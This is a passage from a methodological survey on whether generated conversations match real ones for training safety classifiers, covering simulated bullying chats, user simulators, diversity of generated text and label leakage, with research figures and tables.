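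The victim's supporters differ most between the real and generated chats. In the teenagers' chats they fought back, with commands or accusations making up about 20% of their messages, compared with 9% of the bullies'. They also joked now and then. The generated supporters mostly apologised or defended someone, which accounted for 99% of their messages in Grok's chats and 25% in the teenagers'. A GPT model sorted the messages into these categories, so its mistakes affect the figures, but classification errors alone are unlikely to explain a gap that large. A classifier trained on such generated chats will rarely see the victim's side attack anyone, and could learn to treat everything from that side as harmless.

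Smaller differences also suggest that the generated characters stick to their roles. Victims said "I" or "me" more often in the generated chats (10% to 13% of tokens, against 8% in the teenagers' chats), and bullies said "you" less often (4% to 6%, against 8%). Grok and Llama wrote too many sexist insults and insults about relatives. Grok also wrote racist insults, which the teenagers' chats did not contain.

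#### How hostility develops over a chat

Kazemi and colleagues compared how the conversations developed by dividing each chat into 20 equal stretches and averaging the toxicity scores in each stretch. Scores in the teenagers' chats started at about 0.23 to 0.26, peaked again at 0.26 near the middle and fell to between 0.13 and 0.16 at the end, so the bullying did not simply build up.

Llama came closest to the teenagers' level of toxicity throughout. GPT's curve had roughly the same shape as the teenagers' (a correlation of 0.55) but was much lower. Grok's was much higher and tended to move in the opposite direction (−0.33). Grok's divergence was still only 0.0067, because the calculation scales each curve to add up to one, and two fairly flat curves then overlap heavily even if one rises while the other falls.

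Correlations over 20 points are imprecise. If the stretches were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.14 to 0.80 for GPT and from −0.67 to 0.13 for Grok. The evidence for differences in level is therefore much stronger than the evidence that any model gets the timing right or wrong.

#### What human raters noticed

Three researchers read 99 excerpts of 20 messages each, without knowing which were generated. They gave the teenagers' chats 4.38 out of 5 for social realism, Llama's 4.36, GPT's 4.11 and Grok's 4.04. Grok's chats scored higher than the teenagers' (4.71 against 4.51) on whether people behaved as their roles would suggest, even though Grok's supporters did almost nothing but defend. Perhaps characters are easier to recognise when they stick to their roles more consistently than real people do.

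Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was −0.03 for the raters' realism scores, which is no better than chance. Kazemi and colleagues explain that kappa is misleading when nearly all ratings are 4 or 5, and a measure that corrects for this gives 0.86. Together, the figures suggest that the raters agreed all the conversations were fairly realistic, but that their scores contain little information about which ones were more realistic.

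They found bullying in only 16 of GPT's 24 excerpts (66.7%), but in every excerpt from the other three sources. The other eight GPT excerpts may come from chats that contain bullying elsewhere, but a builder who labels every GPT chat as bullying because GPT was prompted to include it will get some labels wrong.

Other work suggests that people are generally poor at telling generated conversations from real ones. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) tested how often participants took Reddit discussions generated by GPT-4o or Llama 3 for human ones when shown a mix of real and generated threads. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) accepts that generated conversations can pass such tests, but attributes this to the limits of human perception. Its classifiers told human and generated social media text apart 70% to 80% of the time. Generated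 text can pass with readers and still be detected by a classifier, because a classifier can pick up small differences in frequency that no reader would notice in one thread.

#### How far the results carry

The reference set has only ten chats, and it covers the scenarios unevenly. The ballet scenario accounts for 49% of the teenagers' messages but 32% of GPT's, and the dancing video accounts for 19% of the teenagers' and 32% of GPT's. Some of the differences in the pooled figures may therefore come from the mix of scenarios. The teenagers were also playing roles, so the comparison shows how closely the models match acted bullying, which may be more or less harsh than real bullying. All three generators are old, and newer ones may write differently, particularly in how much hostility they produce.

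*ThreadBench* (2026) is a larger reference for ordinary discussions. It provides 9,817 real Reddit threads from eight domains and 12 measures for comparing whole threads on features such as tone, interaction and form. A builder who generates Reddit threads, as Suvarna and colleagues did, could use it to check whether the generated threads, as a set, resemble real ones.

### Simulated users of chatbots

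To generate chatbot conversations, dataset builders usually have one model, called a *user simulator*, play the user while another responds as the chatbot. Most research on user simulators concerns chatbot evaluation rather than safety data, but a simulator's faults also carry over into a dataset of generated chats.

In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) built realsim, a framework for comparing simulated users with real ones. They selected 1,000 English conversations in which a real user pursued one task over at least four turns, covering 16 domains from cybersecurity to poetry. GPT-4o-mini summarised each user's aim, such as drafting an email or learning about a drug, in under 20 words. Seven simulators then simulated users with the same aims in conversations with a chatbot. One was UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages. The other six were GPT-4o-mini,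 GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemma 3, each with either a *generic* persona (a human user) or an *informed* one that fitted the scenario, such as "a newly diagnosed adult with type 2 diabetes".

The researchers compared the two sets on eight dimensions:

- the length of the conversation
- what the user asks the chatbot to do
- feedback on the chatbot's answers
- emotion
- personal information that the user reveals
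- what the user seems to know about the subject
- readability and richness of vocabulary
- errors in grammar and spelling

The table shows some of the results. The last two columns give total variation distances from real users, in percentage points.

| User | Words per conversation | Lexical richness | Error rate | Distance in feedback | Distance in personal information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
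| Real people | 150 | 59.0 | 9.2 | | |
| UserLM | 90 | 21.4 | 10.8 | 6.7 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, generic | 418 | 112.4 | 2.1 | 45.4 | 49.6 |
| Gemma 3, generic | 309 | 112.6 | 2.0 | 27.6 | 57.9 |
| GPT-5.2, generic | 659 | 153.4 | 9.9 | 27.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.2, informed | 2,102 | 129.5 | 6.5 | 27.3 | 91.5 |

Real users wrote about 21 words per message. GPT-5.2 with an informed persona wrote about 300, despite a prompt stating that people are lazy about typing and don't give all their information at the start. The prompted simulators praised the chatbot much more than real users did and told it more about their relationships, past and plans. They also made fewer mistakes, except for GPT-5.2 with a generic persona, which made slightly more.

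A more detailed "informed" persona made some of this worse. For all three models, it lengthened conversations and increased their distance from real ones in personal information. The models apparently mention each detail of the persona, whereas a real person with diabetes may not bring it up.

Sun and colleagues found in *CASE-Bench* that the description of the user influenced models' safety judgements more than any other part of the context. If simulated users volunteer their jobs, histories and reasons, which real users often leave out, a classifier trained on those conversations gets little practice with the short, unexplained requests it will have to judge after release.

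The short summaries explain some of the mismatch. In one real conversation, the user pasted a clinical case with vital signs and examination findings and asked for a diagnosis. UserLM received only the summary, which didn't describe the patient, and invented a 13-year-old boy having a panic attack. The comparison therefore measures how well a simulator fills in missing details as well as how well it imitates the way users write. Giving the simulator more detail about the situation may produce a closer match, but the simulator might then recite that detail.

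#### Training a model on real users

Chatbots are trained to give complete, polite and well-organised answers, which prepares them poorly for playing a user. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) therefore trained UserLM on the user's side of 343,951 conversations from WildChat, an archive of real exchanges with ChatGPT. For each conversation, GPT-4o wrote a general description of what the user wanted. UserLM learned to use that description and the conversation so far to write the user's next message or end the conversation.

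They then measured *perplexity* on real users' messages that UserLM had not seen. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each step, so a lower number means better prediction. On conversations from a different archive, UserLM scored 7.4, compared with 36.3 for a prompted assistant model of the same size. UserLM was also better at stopping when real users had stopped, while the prompted assistants rarely ended a conversation. A detector of machine-written text rated UserLM's opening messages 80% likely to be human on average, compared with 90% for real users' messages and 3% for GPT-4o's.

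After the same training on user messages, the larger and better of two assistant models had a higher (worse) perplexity than the smaller one, at 27.3 compared with 18.5. Both did worse than models that had never been trained as assistants.

In the tests by Liu and colleagues, UserLM was the closest to real users on most measures, but the test setup weakens that result. UserLM was trained on WildChat, which also supplied some of the reference conversations. Liu and colleagues also followed the UserLM developers' advice to reject messages shorter than 3 words or longer than 25, so part of the match in length comes from this filter. The filter also excludes the long pasted texts that some real users send.

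UserLM's lexical richness of 21.4, against 59.0 for real users, is harder to explain, because Naous and colleagues had found its opening messages as varied in vocabulary as people's. They measured variety across separate opening messages, while realsim measures it over all the messages together. Both results could be right if UserLM's openings are varied but its later turns are repetitive, and in another of their experiments UserLM did repeat required information more than prompted simulators did. If that is the reason, a test of opening messages alone would miss the repetition.

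#### Newer simulators and other tasks

Mehri and colleagues tested 24 user simulators, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat. A language model described each user's behaviour, such as how they made requests and reacted to answers. The researchers converted these descriptions into numbers and sorted them into 500 groups of similar behaviour. They calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the distributions of real and simulated users across these groups.

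They also calculated it between two sets of real users with similar aims, which shows how small the divergence can get:

| Comparison with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| HumanLM, a trained simulator | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| UserLM | 0.349 | 0.411 |

Even the best simulators differed from real users about nine times as much as real users differed from each other on coding, and about 20 times as much on writing. These values can't be compared with those for the bullying chats, which used only a few categories. On coding, Gemini missed terse, businesslike and commanding users, and added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm. Having Gemini and GPT-5.4 each write some of the conversations reduced the divergence only slightly, to 0.226 on coding and 0.459 on writing.

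The choice of features strongly affected the results. When Mehri and colleagues compared raw conversations instead of descriptions of behaviour, every simulator looked close to real users, because simulated and real users had the same aims and so used many of the same words. A comparison based on topic or vocabulary would have missed most of the difference in behaviour.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, avoided the problem of incomplete summaries by giving people and simulators the same instructions. They had 451 people play customers of an airline or a shop in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. On an index from 0 to 100 that combines behaviour, task success and ratings of the chatbot, separate groups of people scored 92.7 against one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Only 1% of GPT-4o's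 messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's.

The behavioural part of this index compares averages, so a simulator whose customers all behaved like the average person would score well on it. The real gap may therefore be larger than the scores show.

UserLM scored only 62.0 on this index and HumanLM 46.9, the lowest of the trained simulators. UserLM sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent instead of playing the user. HumanLM had matched the best general models on coding, so a simulator's success on one kind of conversation is poor evidence that it will do well on another. Anyone building a safety dataset with simulated users needs to test them on the kind of conversation it will contain.

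A simulated user can be harder for a chatbot to work with without being more realistic. Naous and colleagues found that GPT-4o's score on coding and mathematics tasks fell from 74.6% to 57.4% when UserLM played the user instead of another GPT-4o. They took the lower figure as the more realistic estimate, but had no human users on the same tasks to check it against. Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared human and simulated users on the same tasks. The chatbot completed 63.6% of tasks with people, more when most general models played the user (up to 77.8%), and fewer with the trained simulators. The researchers attribute the lower scores to the trained simulators' difficulty in following instructions, not to greater realism.

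Better prompts may not solve the problem either. Rewriting GPT-5-mini's prompt to correct the faults already found moved some features closer to people's, but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6. That trial covered only 50 tasks, and another prompt might work better. None of these studies covers models released in the second half of 2026.

### Choosing the real conversations to compare with

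All of these distances depend on the reference, and for sensitive subjects it is often unclear what the reference should be. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) faced this problem when they built *VERA-MH*, a test of how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. Their early simulated users wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time, put their states of mind between asterisks and thanked the chatbot profusely. The researchers changed the instructions, including by telling the simulated users to leave if they no longer expected to learn anything useful.

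Clinicians rated the resulting conversations for realism, but Belli and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from those ratings. Clinicians probably know talk therapy best, and people are usually much more direct with a chatbot than with a therapist. A simulated user who talks like a therapy patient could therefore seem realistic to a clinician but be unlike anyone who uses the chatbot. Measuring how closely the conversations match therapy transcripts would have the same problem.

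The reference conversations in the other studies also have gaps. The WildChat conversations in realsim come from the part of the archive that excludes toxic ones. They show how people ask for help with a CV or a travel plan, but users who want something harmful may write quite differently. The customers in the airline and shop tasks were paid participants playing a part, and the teenagers in the bullying chats were also role-playing. Role play can be a reasonable reference when nothing better is available, as long as the builder reports a close match as a match to role play.

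### A test for a new dataset

The studies suggest a procedure that a builder can follow before using a generated set:

1. **Match the scenarios.** Collect real conversations of the kind that the classifier will have to judge, summarise the situation in each and generate one conversation per summary. Then compare equal numbers from each scenario, so that a difference in topics doesn't look like a difference in behaviour. If some of the real conversations served to improve the prompt, use others for the test.

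2. **Choose the features in advance.** They should include whatever could affect the label, such as who speaks, how long the messages are, how much hostility there is, who it comes from and when it appears. For chatbot users, add how much they reveal about themselves and how they react to answers. Measure amounts as well as shares, since shares alone would have made Grok's swearing look accurate.

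3. **Calculate the distances.** Total variation suits categories, and the Wasserstein distance suits numbers such as word counts. For each feature, also list what the generated set has too much or too little of, because that is what the builder can try to correct.

4. **Compare the real data with itself.** Split the real conversations at random into two halves and calculate the same distances between them. Repeat this many times to get a range, then compare generated sets of the same size as one half with the real halves. A feature matches if the generated set is no further from the real data than the two halves usually are from each other.

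The sample sizes have to match because small samples differ by chance. With 5,000 conversations in each set and 500 groups, as in the study by Mehri and colleagues, chance alone would produce a divergence of about 0.025, nearly all of the 0.028 they found between real users on coding. The split should also keep each conversation whole, because messages from one chat involve the same people and the same quarrel. If the 2,192 messages in the teenagers' chats were independent, two random halves would differ in their role shares by only about 0.0007. Five whole chats could differ from the other five by far more, perhaps by more than the 0.001 that separated Grok from the teenagers.

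## How varied generated conversations are

A generated set can match real conversations on many of the features in the last section and still be repetitive. *Diversity* means how much of the range of real conversations a generated set covers. The words people use, the ways they react and the kinds of conversation they have need separate measurements, because a set can vary in one of these but not the others.

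The bullying chats Grok generated had plenty of swearing but hardly any variety in how the victim's supporters reacted. A set could also vary in both insults and reactions but contain only quarrels between classmates. A classifier trained on it might then fail on arguments between neighbours.

### Words

In *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) measured how varied the insults in generated text are. They wanted to train *detoxification* models, which rewrite a toxic sentence as a civil one with the same meaning. The existing ParaDetox collection pairs toxic sentences that people wrote with neutral versions. The researchers kept the neutral sentences and had five language models write new toxic versions of them, as well as toxic versions of negative reviews from another dataset. The researchers then trained a detoxification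 model on each set and tested all of the models on human-written toxic sentences from ParaDetox.

| Toxic sentences in the training data | Distinct insults in the training data | Joint score | Distinct insults left after rewriting the test sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 390 | 0.481 | 34 |
| Generated from ParaDetox's neutral sentences (five sets) | 293–367 | 0.428–0.459 | 36–45 |
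| Generated from negative reviews (five sets) | 326–386 | 0.322–0.362 | 40–49 |

The joint score combines how civil the rewritten sentences are, how well they keep the meaning and how fluent they are.

Pletenev and colleagues blame the generators' narrow vocabulary. The larger Qwen3 model used a single swear word 15,413 times, while the most common one in the human data appeared 6,080 times. But their figures give this explanation limited support, because the sets made from reviews contain more distinct insults on average than the generated ParaDetox sets (360 against 326) and still produced much worse models. For the review sets, the researchers point to another cause, which is that the generators often changed the meaning of already negative sentences when adding insults.

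Counting distinct words also ignores how often each one occurs. The *effective number* of words takes this into account:

N = exp(−Σ p(i) ln p(i)),

where p(i) is the share of word i. Five equally common words give N = 5, and N approaches 1 as a single word crowds out the others. For the five commonest insults in each set, N is 4.1 in the human data, 4.2 for the smaller Llama 3 model and 3.7 for the larger Qwen3 model. Qwen3 was therefore more repetitive than Llama, yet its data trained the better detoxification model from both sources (0.455 against 0.434, and 0.338 against 0.322). Rarer insults may matter more, but overuse of the common ones doesn't seem to decide the result.

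The human data also had an advantage unrelated to variety, because they came from the same collection as the test sentences and so matched their style. Testing on toxic sentences from a different platform would show how much of the gap is due to this match.

### Reactions

In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua describe a month of trying to train a user simulator on generated replies. They are on the Stanford team that built HumanLM, one of the trained simulators discussed in the last section.

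Wu and Khatua give the example of a Reddit post that asks whether social media and politics are ruining your life. A model with a simple prompt gave a balanced answer. When the prompt told it to behave more like a person, it took a side, but its reasons for agreeing or disagreeing varied little over many attempts. Real commenters also mocked the post, replied with strong feeling or analysed why Reddit was becoming political. Even those who simply disagreed gave less predictable reasons, such as that ignoring politics is a privilege many people don't have. Wu and Khatua don't count the reactions, so this one example doesn't show how common the problem is.

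They then compared real and generated Reddit replies by how predictable they were. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, calculated the probability of each word in a reply, given the words before it. Wu and Khatua averaged the logarithms:

mean log-probability = (1/n) Σ ln p(word i | earlier words).

A reply that Qwen could easily have written scores close to zero, and one it would be unlikely to write scores far below zero. (The perplexity in the last section expresses the same quantity on another scale.) GPT-4o-mini's replies fell in the same narrow, high range as Qwen's, although different companies trained the two models. Human replies spread over a much wider and lower range. Some of that spread probably doesn't reflect differences of opinion, because typing errors, slang and obscure names also lower a reply's score.

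Wu and Khatua also trained one model on 10,000 generated replies and another on about 10,000 real ones, using the same method and amount of computing. The reward measured how closely the model's reply resembled the one in the data. This reward rose steadily on the generated replies but barely moved on the real ones. Testing the method only on generated data would have suggested that it worked.

The second model may have learned something about people even though its reward stayed flat. A post could have attracted many different replies, so even a model that had learned the whole range would usually produce one that differs from the real reply. Generated replies resemble each other, so a model can score well on them by learning the typical reply. The team then used real data for its simulator, but *HumanLM* (2026) leaves the simulator's diversity to future work.

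#### Whether different models react alike

The overlap between GPT-4o-mini and Qwen suggests that a second generator may add little variety. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Artificial Hivemind* with 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users. They collected 50 answers to each request from every model and report 25 models in detail. They converted each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and scored the similarity of pairs of answers, with 1 meaning identical. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two related models once wrote the same motto word for word.

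These figures look extreme next to the similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 between answers to unrelated requests, but Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. They reanalysed the original data and compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as one that calls time a river and one that calls it a thief. Such pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling setting intended to increase variety. The raw scores therefore exaggerate the repetition, though some of it is real.

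Neither study can show that models are less varied than people, because neither has a usable set of human answers. In a new sample by Schaeffer and colleagues, about 80% of the models' answers compared time to a river, but that is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time. They ran a small pilot to collect human answers, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

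One cause of the repetition may be the way companies train chatbots. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, examined 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. Raters still tended to find the more conventional answer more helpful, meaning the one that a model without chatbot training considered more probable. Zhang, Yu and colleagues show mathematically that training on such ratings sharpens a model's preferences. Among equally good answers, the new probability of answer y is proportional to the old one raised to a power γ greater than 1:

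p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y)^γ.

Suppose a model originally agrees with a post 50% of the time, disagrees 30% and mocks it 20%. With γ = 3, these shares become 78%, 17% and 5%. The model can still mock the post, so a different prompt may make it do so more often.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), however, reports that a model's output can be more varied than the data it should match, depending on the model and the dataset. Builders should therefore measure variety before trying to increase it.

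### Kinds of conversation

A classifier also needs examples of the different kinds of conversation it will classify. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) measured how many examples of each kind are necessary and tested whether examples of one kind can replace those of another.

The classifiers were *probes*, small programs that read a language model's internal activity as it processes a conversation. Each had to recognise one of three concepts: a high-stakes situation, a reply that could harm a person, or a reply that follows the user's instruction. Each concept had four to six test sets, 14 in all, with a different kind of conversation in each. The four sets for high-stakes situations were general chats, medical documents, doctor-patient conversations, and exchanges with an assistant that operates software tools.

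Four generators wrote the training conversations. Checkervarty trained probes on between 10 and 590 of them and scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The *half-gain size* is the number of training conversations at which a probe reaches half of its total improvement. The table gives medians for generated data.

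| Concept | Kinds | Half-gain size, test set's own kind only | Half-gain size, all kinds mixed | Share of the gain left without the test set's own kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 4 | 7 | 8 | 95% |
| Harmful reply | 4 | 7 | 18 | 90% |
| Following instructions | 6 | 11 | 117 | 67% |

For each kind, the probe needed only about 7 to 11 conversations of that kind to reach the halfway point, whichever concept it had to recognise. The concepts differed in how much the other kinds helped. A probe that learned about high-stakes situations from medical documents could also recognise them in chats. But a probe that learned to spot unjustified refusals learned much less about replies that contradict a document or answer an earlier question again, so most of the examples in a mixed set were of little use for any one test.

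A finished classifier needs more conversations than it takes to get half of the improvement. Probes for harmful replies kept improving noticeably up to 110 or 170 conversations for three of the four generators, and up to 350 for the fourth. Probes trained on generated conversations reached a median AUROC of only 0.84 to 0.96, compared with 0.99 to 1.00 for real conversations of the right kind, and adding more generated conversations of the same kind did not close the gap.

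#### The transfer test

A builder can estimate how well the kinds substitute for one another before generating a full dataset:

1. List the kinds of conversation that the classifier should handle. Call their number K.
2. Generate a small set in which every conversation has a tag for its kind, with positive and negative examples of each.
3. Train a classifier on one kind and calculate its AUROC on the others. Repeat this for every kind and take the median, T.
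4. Estimate how many times more data a mixed set needs than a set of a single kind: R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T).

If a classifier transfers perfectly, T is 1 and R is 1, so the kinds are interchangeable. If it does no better than chance on other kinds, T is 0.5 and R equals K, so every kind needs its full number of examples. For harmful replies, T was 0.86 on generated data, which gives R = 1 + 2 × 3 × 0.14 ≈ 1.8. Multiplying by the 7 conversations needed for a single kind gives about 13, reasonably close to the measured 18.

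The estimate was much worse for instruction-following. Generated conversations gave a T of 0.80, so R is 3 and the predicted half-gain size is 33, but the measured size was 117. Real conversations gave a T of 0.59 and a prediction of about 87, close to the 75 that Checkervarty measured on real data. The kinds of conversation probably look more interchangeable in generated data because the same model wrote them all in a similar style. The formula came within a factor of two of the measured R for 12 of 14 test sets with real data, but for 8 of 13 with generated data. Even a few real conversations of each kind would therefore make the test more trustworthy.

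A dataset of statements in context might usefully be divided into kinds by the reason context changes a label, such as friendly swearing, counter speech, quotation or sarcasm. Checkervarty didn't test these kinds. Examples of friendly swearing seem unlikely to teach a classifier much about counter speech, but a builder can measure this. The test can't reveal a kind missing from the list.

### Ways to add variety

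#### Personas and rewording

Many builders give the generator a different persona for each text. Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025), in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, tested how much this varies the wording. One of their measures was the compression ratio, which is how many times smaller a file of the texts becomes when compressed. Repetitive text compresses more, so a lower ratio means more variety. Two sets of requests written by models from personas had ratios of 2.84 and 3.20, compared with 2.47 and 2.58 for two sets written by people.

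They also had models answer 100 creative-writing requests. Llama 3.3's answers had a ratio of 2.77 without a persona and 2.71 with one. Limiting the answers to about the length of a human answer lowered the ratio more than the persona did, to 2.57. Doing both lowered it to 2.51, the same as for the human answers. A short persona such as "a PR manager" worked about as well as a detailed one, which is useful because detailed personas made simulated users reveal far too much about themselves in the realsim tests.

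More varied wording does not necessarily bring new ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded a request for metaphors in five ways, one of which told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five rewordings made the answers' embeddings more varied. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a model could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be due to chance. This suggests that adding personas to generated conversations may only vary the phrasing of the same few reactions.

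#### Attribute grids

With a grid, the generator writes conversations for every combination of items from several lists, such as personas, scenarios and labels. The roughly 53,000 dialogues in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* came from only 10 personas and 200 scenarios, so each scenario appears about 270 times on average. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a safety classifier, uses a much finer division into 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories.

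Checkervarty's results show that listing the kinds of conversation to generate is more worthwhile for some concepts than for others. One prompt gave the generators only a definition of the concept and an example, and another also described every kind of conversation in the test. With 590 conversations, the added description raised the AUROC for instruction-following by 0.14 to 0.18 with three of the four generators. For harmful replies, it raised the AUROC by at most 0.03. This fits the transfer results, since a list matters most when the kinds can't substitute for one another. The list matched the test sets exactly, and a builder who hasn't seen the platform's conversations can't count on that.

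#### Several generators

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, had 18 open models write 50 answers to each of 1,000 open-ended requests. Their score is the total quality of the distinct answers divided by the highest possible total. The best single model scored 23.8%. Choosing the best model for each request would have scored 33.0%, so different models are good at different requests. Picking a model at random scored 18.1%, partly because the pool included weak models.

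The 18.1% figure measures variety among one model's answers to a single request, not across a whole dataset, so random choice can still be useful for a safety dataset. But it shows that adding weak generators has a downside.

In Checkervarty's experiments, the benefit of combining four generators depended on the concept. Using four instead of one raised the average AUROC from 0.838 to 0.939 for high-stakes situations but made little difference for harmful replies. For instruction-following, the combined set did worse than Llama's data alone on four of the six test sets. Each generator contributed 50 conversations, so the larger pools also had more data. With 600 conversations per generator, where extra data should matter less, the gain for high-stakes situations was about half as large (0.884 to 0.933).

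#### Several answers in one request

A generator that writes one context per request tends to return the most typical one each time. Requesting several at once encourages variety. In *verbalized sampling*, proposed by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, the model also gives a probability for each answer. The prompt can restrict the output to unlikely answers, such as those with a probability below 10%. In creative writing, the method increased diversity 1.6 to 2.1 times compared with requests for one text. In simulated conversations about donating to charity, donation amounts were closer to those real people gave, and simulated donors resisted or changed their minds more realistically. Quality fell when they requested too many answers at once.

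The method can also lower quality on newer models. *Creative Priming* (2026) found that verbalized sampling gave more varied answers than its own method on all four models it tested, but a judge's quality score fell from 89.7 to 85.2 for GPT-5.4 and from 90.6 to 83.2 for GPT-5-nano. A builder who asks for unlikely contexts should therefore expect to discard more of them.

#### Real conversations as seeds

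Wu and Khatua suggest using a small amount of real data to guide generation. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Asthana, Ion and Collins Thompson (2026) tested several ways of doing this with mathematics tutoring and emotional support conversations. In the simplest, a model was given real examples and a scenario based on a real conversation, and wrote the whole dialogue. In the others, a separate program learned from real conversations how moves such as questions, hints and expressions of confusion follow one another. It then planned a sequence of moves, and a language model put each one into words.

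The table shows the results for tutoring with GPT-5.6 Terra as the writer. *Fidelity* measures how well the generated conversations stay within the range of real ones, and *coverage* measures how much of that range they span. Both have a maximum of 1.

| Source of the conversations | Fidelity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Other real conversations | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Model with examples and scenarios | 0.44 | 0.09 |
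| Planner that seeks the highest-scoring sequence | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| Planner that samples sequences in proportion to their score | 0.87 | 0.57 |

The two planners used the same score, which was higher for sequences that resembled real ones. The planner that optimized for the highest score kept producing one common type of conversation, so its output was realistic but not varied. The other planner also produced less common types, and its conversations trained better classifiers. On real tutoring sessions, classifiers predicting whether a student's confusion was resolved scored 0.65 when trained on this planner's conversations, 0.50 when trained on the prompted model's and 0.79 when trained on real ones. No generated set helped much in training classifiers to detect when a session drifted off topic.

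These figures depend heavily on the definition of coverage. By a looser measure in the same paper, the prompted approach covered 67% of real tutoring conversations and the better planner 89%. The planners also had an advantage because they were trained on some of the features that the measures use. Asthana and colleagues did not check whether the finished text followed the planned moves. To use the method for online arguments, a builder would first need a list of moves, such as insulting, joking, defending and changing the subject, and enough real threads to learn their order.

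Real seeds also pass on the peculiarities of their source. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) trained user simulators on different collections of real chats and gave them the same aims. A classifier trained only on the real chats identified which of two collections a simulator had been trained on with 59% to 75% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Seeds from one forum may therefore produce varied conversations that all still resemble that forum's.

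A random sample of real conversations can be about as varied as generated ones. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) measured how much users differed from one another in what their chats revealed about them. Random users of WildChat scored 0.656, within the range of three generated datasets (0.649 to 0.706), partly because many talked only about coding. A subset of 5,000 users, filtered and chosen for variety, scored 0.737.

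## How the generating instructions leak into the labels

*ModelCitizens* prompted GPT-4o to write hostile threads as harmful contexts and constructive discussions, such as one about a common misconception, as benign contexts. Threads written to such different instructions will probably differ in more than harm. The benign ones may be calmer or longer, or use words such as "myth" more often. A classifier that learns to rely on those words can do well on the dataset without assessing the statement itself. On a real forum, it might label an insult benign because a nearby comment contains the word "myth".

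*Label leakage* means traces of the intended label in generated text that let a classifier guess the label without judging harm. Even the setting can leak the label. In *COBRA Frames*, workplaces appeared in about 28% of the offensive contexts and 6% of the harmless ones. If the two kinds of context were equally common, labeling those that mention a workplace offensive and the rest harmless would be right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

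Two other faults can produce similar classifier scores. If the harmful texts come from one source and the harmless texts from another, the classifier can learn to recognise the source. The generator may also fail to follow the prompt, which makes the label wrong.

### Guessing the label from half of an example

Researchers knew about this problem before language models wrote training data. In *natural language inference*, a program reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether, given the premise, the hypothesis must be true, might be true, or must be false. To build SNLI, a large collection of these sentence pairs, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise,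 it should have been right about a third of the time, but it was right 67.0% of the time.

Many workers wrote a false hypothesis by negating something, so "nobody" and "no" became signs of that label. For a hypothesis that might be true, they often added an adjective or a purpose, which made those sentences longer. Some of the workers' habits probably came from the instructions, which gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a true hypothesis. Both "animal" and "outdoors" became signs of a true one. These habits also inflated the scores of programs that saw both sentences. The best program that Gururangan and colleagues tested scored 93.4% on examples whose labels the hypothesis-only classifier had guessed correctly, but 72.7% on the rest.

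Language models leave stronger traces than crowd workers when they write the hypotheses. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave the crowd workers' instructions to three older models and collected about 134,000 training pairs from each. They trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone. The table shows each classifier's accuracy, where chance is about 33%.

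| Writer of the training hypotheses | Tested on people's | Tested on Llama 2's | Tested on Mistral 7B's | Tested on GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama 2 | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral 7B | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

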